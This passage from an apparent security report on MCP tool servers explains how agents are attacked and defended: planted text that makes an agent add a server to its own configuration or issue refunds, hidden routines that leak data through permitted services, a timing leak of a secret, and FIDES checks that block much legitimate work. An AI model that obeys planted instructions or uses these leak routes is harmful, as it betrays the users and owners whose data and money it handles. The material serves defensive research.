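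Another tool in the Git server, "git_init", which Anthropic later removed, shows why the outer boundary has to stay fixed. It could turn any writable folder into a new project, including the one that holds a user's login keys. A later call could then read the keys and still pass a check that it stayed inside the project. A sandbox tied to the original working folder should block "git_init" from creating a project there, but Huang and colleagues ran their full three-part test only on "git_add".

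Developers often keep passwords in a settings file in the project folder, so a policy that allows access to the whole folder also exposes the passwords. Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurately their method drew the boundaries. They suggest that MCP let each tool declare the files it needs, so that a host could show the request to the user and enforce it.

The shop can run the same three tests on its own sandbox with a fake key. This is worth doing because in several incidents in 2026, AI agents got out of test environments that people had misconfigured.

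### The dispute over starting local servers

Sandboxing is also relevant to a dispute about how local connectors start. The host runs a command from its configuration file, and MCP's software kits pass that command to the operating system. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical design flaw. The kits don't check whether the command starts an MCP server. If it does something else, the kit reports an error only after the command has run.

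OX, which sells security software, ran commands on six live platforms and reported more than 30 problems to the affected projects. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, and it counted more than 7,000 of them on the public internet. Many of its examples are web applications that let visitors add their own MCP servers. In LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, visitors didn't need to log in.

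#### The case for a design flaw

OX Security argues that thousands of developers inherit this behaviour from the official kits and can't all be expected to discover the danger. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes OX researchers saying that "developers are not security engineers". One change to the kits would protect all the software built on them. OX proposed that developers set the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, a developer who wanted to accept any command would have to switch on an option whose name made the danger clear.

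Flowise, a program for building agents, already filtered commands by allowing only certain programs and removing special characters, but OX bypassed the filter by using one of the permitted programs to run something else. OX presents this as evidence that developers can't fix the problem one project at a time. But OX's own remedy, a list of safe programs in the official kits, would have the same weakness unless it also specified which arguments each program could take.

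#### The case for expected behaviour

Anthropic declined to change the design. According to ITPro, it told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because changing the configuration file "requires explicit user permission". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author offers a rival product, quotes another reply that calls the design "a secure default". LangChain and FastMCP, whose software builds on the official kits, gave similar answers. Anthropic did update its security policy to advise caution with software that starts local servers.

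This side has a good technical argument. Starting a local server means running somebody's code, and a hostile program can do just as much harm if it is also a valid MCP server. Checking that a command starts a valid MCP server would therefore stop very few attackers. ARMO, a security company, adds that code editors and package managers have run commands from project files for years.

#### Whose permission counts?

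Anthropic's answer works well when the shop's owner chooses a connector for her own laptop and reads the command before she approves it, but badly for a web application, where the visitor who supplies the command may be the attacker. His approval does not protect the company whose computer runs the command. It is fair to blame the application for letting strangers supply it, but an option with an alarming name would have made the mistake harder to overlook.

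The permission can also be missing on a user's own computer. OX reports that planted text could make the agent in Windsurf, an AI code editor, add a server to its own configuration, and that the new server's command then ran without further action by the user. Cursor's developers say users of their editor have to accept such an edit.

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance the US National Security Agency published in May, gives some support to both camps because it calls for careful implementation by developers and clearer protocol specifications. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the agency recommends running tools in a sandbox. OX gives the same advice, and Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk* notes that MCP's own guidance calls for sandboxing when users set up local servers.

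#### What a sandbox would change

A sandbox would limit what a planted command could reach, but it wouldn't stop the command from running. Suppose an attacker adds an entry to the shop's configuration, and the host gives every new entry a sandbox with no network access and no files beyond the program's own. The command would run, but it would have no shop data to steal and no way to send data out. If the attacker instead replaces the command for the existing ticket connector, his program gets that connector's permissions, including the help desk token, but still can't read the shop's saved passwords.

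For this to work, the host has to apply the sandbox before it runs the command, because the command may finish its work before the host detects that it isn't a server. Like the adapter's limits, the policy must also be stored where the attacker can't change it, so it can't be in the same file as the command.

A web application built to run commands from visitors needs a stronger barrier than the shop does, because a flaw in a shared kernel could expose every customer's data to any other customer. Each customer should have a separate virtual machine that contains none of the company's credentials.

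## What gets through when signatures, permissions and sandboxes all work?

Suppose the shop has set up every defence described so far, and a customer claims that his kettle arrived cracked when it didn't. The help desk's event has a valid tag. The order is his, nobody has refunded it, and its price of $40 is under the adapter's cap. The agent issues the refund, and no check fails.

The same can happen with data. Suppose the shop adds a connector that extracts text from documents. It handles ordinary PDFs itself and sends scanned receipts to an outside text-recognition service, the only destination on its egress allowlist. On Monday it reads a complaint letter that contains a customer's home address. On Tuesday it sends a receipt to the service, and a routine the publisher hid in the code adds Monday's letter to the request. The publisher's signature is valid, the connector had permission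 to read both files, and the request goes to a permitted destination.

The defences check who is acting, which operation the agent calls and where data goes, but not whether the shop would want this particular use.

Such a check is hard to write because often nobody has stated the intention in a form a program can test. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise an issue in GitLab, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarises both. Nobody asked for the second summary, but the user would probably welcome it. Planted instructions also lead an agent to do things nobody asked for. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the two cases differ in where the text that caused the change came from and how far the change goes. A program can track where text came from, which helps against planted instructions. It doesn't help with the kettle, because the shop already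 knows who wrote the claim and needs evidence about the kettle itself.

### A signed tool that leaks through a permitted service

The leaking tool that Aun and colleagues ran under Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic sandbox worked much like the document connector. In a session of six calls, the agent summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to a text-recognition service that was supposed to see only financial data, and posted a summary of a press release on a public blog. Each protected document contained a random marker, so a leak would show up when a marker reached a service that shouldn't have it.

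They tried several hidden routines under all seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, with three trials of each.

| What the hidden routine did | Three configurations without kernel controls | Four configurations with them |
|---|---|---|
| Sent documents straight to an attacker's host | Leaked in every trial | Blocked in every trial |
| Added documents from earlier calls to a permitted request | Leaked in every trial | Leaked in every trial |
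| Added files that the tool could read but the call didn't need | Leaked in every trial | Leaked in every trial |

MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as designed, since it controls where a process may send data and not which data it sends.

Aun and colleagues then had a language model write hidden routines for a tool that reads notes. Its 189 attempts produced 91 different programs that did the tool's normal job and leaked data when nothing stopped them. An egress allowlist would stop all 71 that sent the data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. That is 78% overall, but the figure depends on the mix of programs generated. It doesn't predict how an allowlist would do against real attackers, because those who expect one will look for a permitted host.

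The attacker gains from this only if he can read what arrives at the permitted destination. Aun and colleagues assume he may control any destination. In practice, he might run the text-recognition service or have his own account on a large service that the shop also uses. The emails stolen by postmark-mcp also left through a permitted service.

### Germline execution

Aun and colleagues propose a remedy called germline execution, which ensures that hidden code has no secrets to include in the requests it sends, without trying to recognise the code itself. The name comes from the biological theory that nothing a body acquires during its life passes into the cells that produce the next generation.

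Suppose one call gives the document connector both a receipt, which the text-recognition service may see, and a complaint letter, which it may not.

1. When the shop installs the connector, the host starts it in a confined process called the germline. This process loads the connector's code but never receives any customer data.
2. When the agent makes the call, a trusted program called the broker works out which documents each destination may see. It uses the shop's labels and the connector's declared list of destinations, without reading the documents.
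3. The broker copies the germline process and gives the copy the receipt, but only the name of the letter. The copy has no network access, so it hands its request to the broker, which sends it to the service and returns the reply. The broker then destroys the copy.
4. The broker makes a second copy with both documents, which produces the answer for the agent. If this copy tries to contact the service, the broker doesn't send the request. It compares the request with the first copy's and, if they match, supplies the recorded reply.

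The hidden routine runs in both copies. In the first it has no letter to send, and in the second it has the letter but can't reach the service. A difference between the two requests is also a sign that something is wrong, and the broker can rerun the code to check whether the letter caused the difference.

Honest connectors may need to keep data between calls, such as a login token. The broker holds this data in separate stores and gives each copy of a connector only the store that matches what its destinations are allowed to receive.

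The broker has to make the first copy even if the connector turns out not to need the service, because otherwise the presence or absence of a request could carry information. When Aun and colleagues made copies only on demand, a hostile tool revealed all 64 bits of a secret over 64 calls by choosing when to contact the service.

#### Results

Aun and colleagues ran 51 attack cases three times under each of six arrangements. The arrangements in the first four rows of the table add defences one at a time.

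| Arrangement | Attack runs with a detected leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned key | 114 (74.5%) |
| Labels on the tool's replies added | 108 (70.6%) |
| Sandbox and egress allowlist added | 51 (33.3%) |
| New process for every call added | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline copies, with all documents in one copy | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

Ordinary work finished under every arrangement. Starting a new process for each call made a large difference and requires no new software, provided the connector can't save data in a file between calls. Starting the process took roughly 100 to 290 milliseconds in these tests. A germline call took 10 to 49 milliseconds when it needed one copy and 97 milliseconds when it needed three.

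Four official MCP servers ran under germline execution without changes to their code. They returned the same output as usual in 780 calls, apart from the time reported by a clock tool.

The same team wrote the defence, the attacks and the detector, so other researchers need to repeat the tests. The team plans to release the prototype with the conference version of the paper and to share the attack tools only with researchers who ask. The detector also recognises markers only in plain text and a few common encodings. A proof that the design works for any hidden code is a better reason to expect no leaks than the tests are, but it depends on several assumptions.

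#### Assumptions and exclusions

The copies must be unable to escape their confinement, so a flaw in the operating system's kernel could defeat the design. The germline must hold no data, and the broker checks this before each copy by looking for open channels and shared memory. The broker must work correctly, and the shop's labels must be right. If somebody mislabels the complaint letter as suitable for the text-recognition service, the service will get it.

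Every copy also receives the call's full arguments, because the design treats them as public. Many tools take their data as arguments. A refund tool's "reason" field, for example, may quote the customer. To protect such text, the host would have to move it into a labelled document before the call.

The proof doesn't cover timing, so a connector could encode information in when it sends a request. The broker also can't copy a connector that runs on somebody else's machine. Germline execution controls only the disclosure of data, so a connector could still send a harmful command that contains no secrets, such as one to delete a ticket. The support agent could also still issue the undeserved refund.

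### Labels that follow the data

Germline execution relies on labels that determine who may see each document. Information-flow control extends such labels to everything the agent derives from its data and blocks calls that would break the labels' rules. Two well-known designs, CaMeL and FIDES, use it mainly against prompt injection.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL uses two language models. The first writes a plan from the user's request, and the second reads untrusted data but can't call tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every call. At the shop, the plan might be to read a ticket, extract the amount and refund the order. If the ticket contains instructions to refund ten other orders, they can't add steps because the plan is already written. The ticket could still distort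 the amount that the second model extracts, so the check before the call is still needed.

FIDES comes from Microsoft, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe it in detail. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all the pieces may read the result. If the agent writes a message using Anna's ticket and Ben's, the permitted readers are:

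{owner, help desk, Anna} ∩ {owner, help desk, Ben} = {owner, help desk}

The agent therefore can't send that message to Anna or Ben. A second rule allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if the agent decided on them using trusted data alone.

Applied simply, the second rule would stop the support agent as soon as it read a ticket. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. An isolated model can read the text and answer a fixed question, such as whether the customer reports damage. The planner receives only "yes" or "no", which the shop can decide is safe enough to use for refunds. A planted instruction might change the answer to "yes", but it can't redirect the money. A customer who lies about damage to his kettle also gets a "yes". Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their benchmark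 tests, so their results don't show how well the feature works.

#### What the labels stopped, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks that Progent's developers also used. With GPT-4o and no checks on calls, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either. But they had labelled as untrusted every field the benchmark's attacks used. A real shop wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and the labels don't protect it from text in a field it wrongly trusts.

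The checks also prevented much legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures were intended, since several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the rule against acting on untrusted text blocks the payment. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger model. With its checks turned off, FIDES trailed an ordinary agent by only 6.3 percentage points using o1, compared with 23.7 using GPT-4o. Current models may narrow the gap further, but they can't complete tasks that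 the rules forbid.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which is hard to reconcile with its low completion rate in *SecureClaw*'s rerun. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% for designs of this kind. The loss clearly varies with the model and the rules, so a shop should measure it on its own tasks.

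Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's developers, also argue that these comparisons are unfair. The undefended agent acts freely in the tests, but in real use it would need a person's approval before each consequential action. An agent with labels needs approval only when a call breaks a rule. In their AgentDojo tests, even simple label checks cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

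The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask a person to approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. But if the person misses a planted instruction in the text, the agent will treat it as trusted. The tests assumed that the person approves every request and that nobody is attacking, so they don't show how often people would catch a bad request.

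Labels also don't cover what someone can infer from the agent's actions. If the shop's agent sends a certain email only to customers it suspects of fraud, anyone who gets the email can work out that the shop suspects them, whatever its text. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out too many useful calls.

#### Tools that remember

Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both assume the tools are honest. A tool that secretly keeps data between calls can defeat the labels on its replies.

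Aun and colleagues demonstrated this with CaMeL's published code. Their tool received a private email in its first call and only public data in its second, but it returned the email in its second reply. CaMeL labelled the returned email public because it based the label on the second call. It then let the agent send the email to an untrusted recipient, in both normal and strict mode. When the agent tried to send the same email directly, CaMeL blocked it.

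The attack worked only because the person setting up the agent had declared the tool free of side effects. Without that declaration, CaMeL's default rules blocked the tool's first call. But a shop would probably believe a publisher who said the same of a signed tool. The test used plans written by hand and no language model.

Aun and colleagues didn't test FIDES. Its formal model accounts for stored data when labeling a reply, but only data that the tool is known to read, which wouldn't include a hidden store.

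Germline execution solves the problem for local tools because the broker keeps the stored data and its labels. For remote tools, Aun and colleagues suggest labelling every reply as if it contained the most sensitive data the tool may receive. This stopped a remote tool from leaking data, but it also blocked all three of an honest tool's public posts, whereas ordinary labels blocked one.

### Harmless calls that do harm together

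An agent can leak data by combining tools even when every tool behaves as described and every call is acceptable on its own. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) reports three confirmed cases in a small test system. The agent used one tool to read an internal note, which it was allowed to do, and another to copy the note into an outbox message that the task hadn't called for. Cryptographic hashes of the note and the message matched.

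All three cases involved one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tool information that an attacker had altered to require forwarding. With the original information, the agent only read the note. Ahmed and Abbas rightly don't calculate a general success rate from so few cases.

Taking the outbox away from tasks that didn't need it would probably have prevented these leaks. The support agent is harder to protect because it needs to read customers' orders and email customers, and together those permissions let it send Anna's address to Ben. The shop could write an email adapter that accepts no recipient from the model and includes details only from the order linked to the current ticket.

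Examining every combination this way would be impractical. The 122 tools in Zhang and colleagues' test make 122 × 121 = 14,762 ordered pairs, before counting longer sequences. Labels take less work because people assign them to data and destinations rather than to pairs of tools. The FIDES rule on permitted readers would block the message to Ben whichever tool had fetched Anna's address.

### How tests miscount attacks

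Ahmed and Abbas found the three leaks while auditing their earlier experiment. The original grader had labelled 70 requests as successful attacks or attempted hijacks, but in 58 of them the agent had only completed the authorised task.

The grader's verdict depended partly on whether the tool descriptions were poisoned. An agent that used two tools correctly passed when the descriptions were clean, but the same behaviour could count as a successful attack when they were poisoned. The experiment was therefore bound to find that poisoning worked. Its software tests had all passed, and repeating it would have given the same wrong result.

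The audit found three other problems:

- The experiment recorded 10,200 runs but contained only 180 different requests. The models always chose the likeliest next word, so repeating a request gave the same answer and no new evidence.
- In 84 of the 180 requests, the output didn't meet the test's technical requirements. One model failed this way in all 45 of its requests. A careless reader could have taken that for resistance to attack.
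- The records named several defences, but none of them had changed what the models received. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether any defence worked.

Ahmed and Abbas recommend testing the grader by keeping the record of what the agent did, changing only the label that identifies the run as an attack, and grading it again. If the verdict changes, the grader is faulty. A grader can pass this check and still be wrong. Two reviewers who didn't know which runs were attacks agreed with each other on all 96 usable requests but disagreed with the corrected grader on four.

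A benchmark's size can be misleading too. The 629 security cases in *AgentDojo* (2024) come from pairing its tasks with a few dozen attacker goals, so a defence that handles one goal well may pass many cases at once.

AgentDojo can also overcount successful attacks. It reported three against FIDES with its checks on, but Costa and colleagues read the records and rejected all three. Across the defences they tested, some of the reported successes were plainly errors because the rules had blocked the calls. They also excluded actions that the rules permitted, such as Slack messages without links, and attacks that only altered the text of an answer. Those exclusions are reasonable for testing whether FIDES enforces its rules, but they mean that a score of zero doesn't rule out harm within the rules. If a planted instruction led the support agent to issue a permitted but undeserved refund, this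 grading wouldn't count it as a successful attack.
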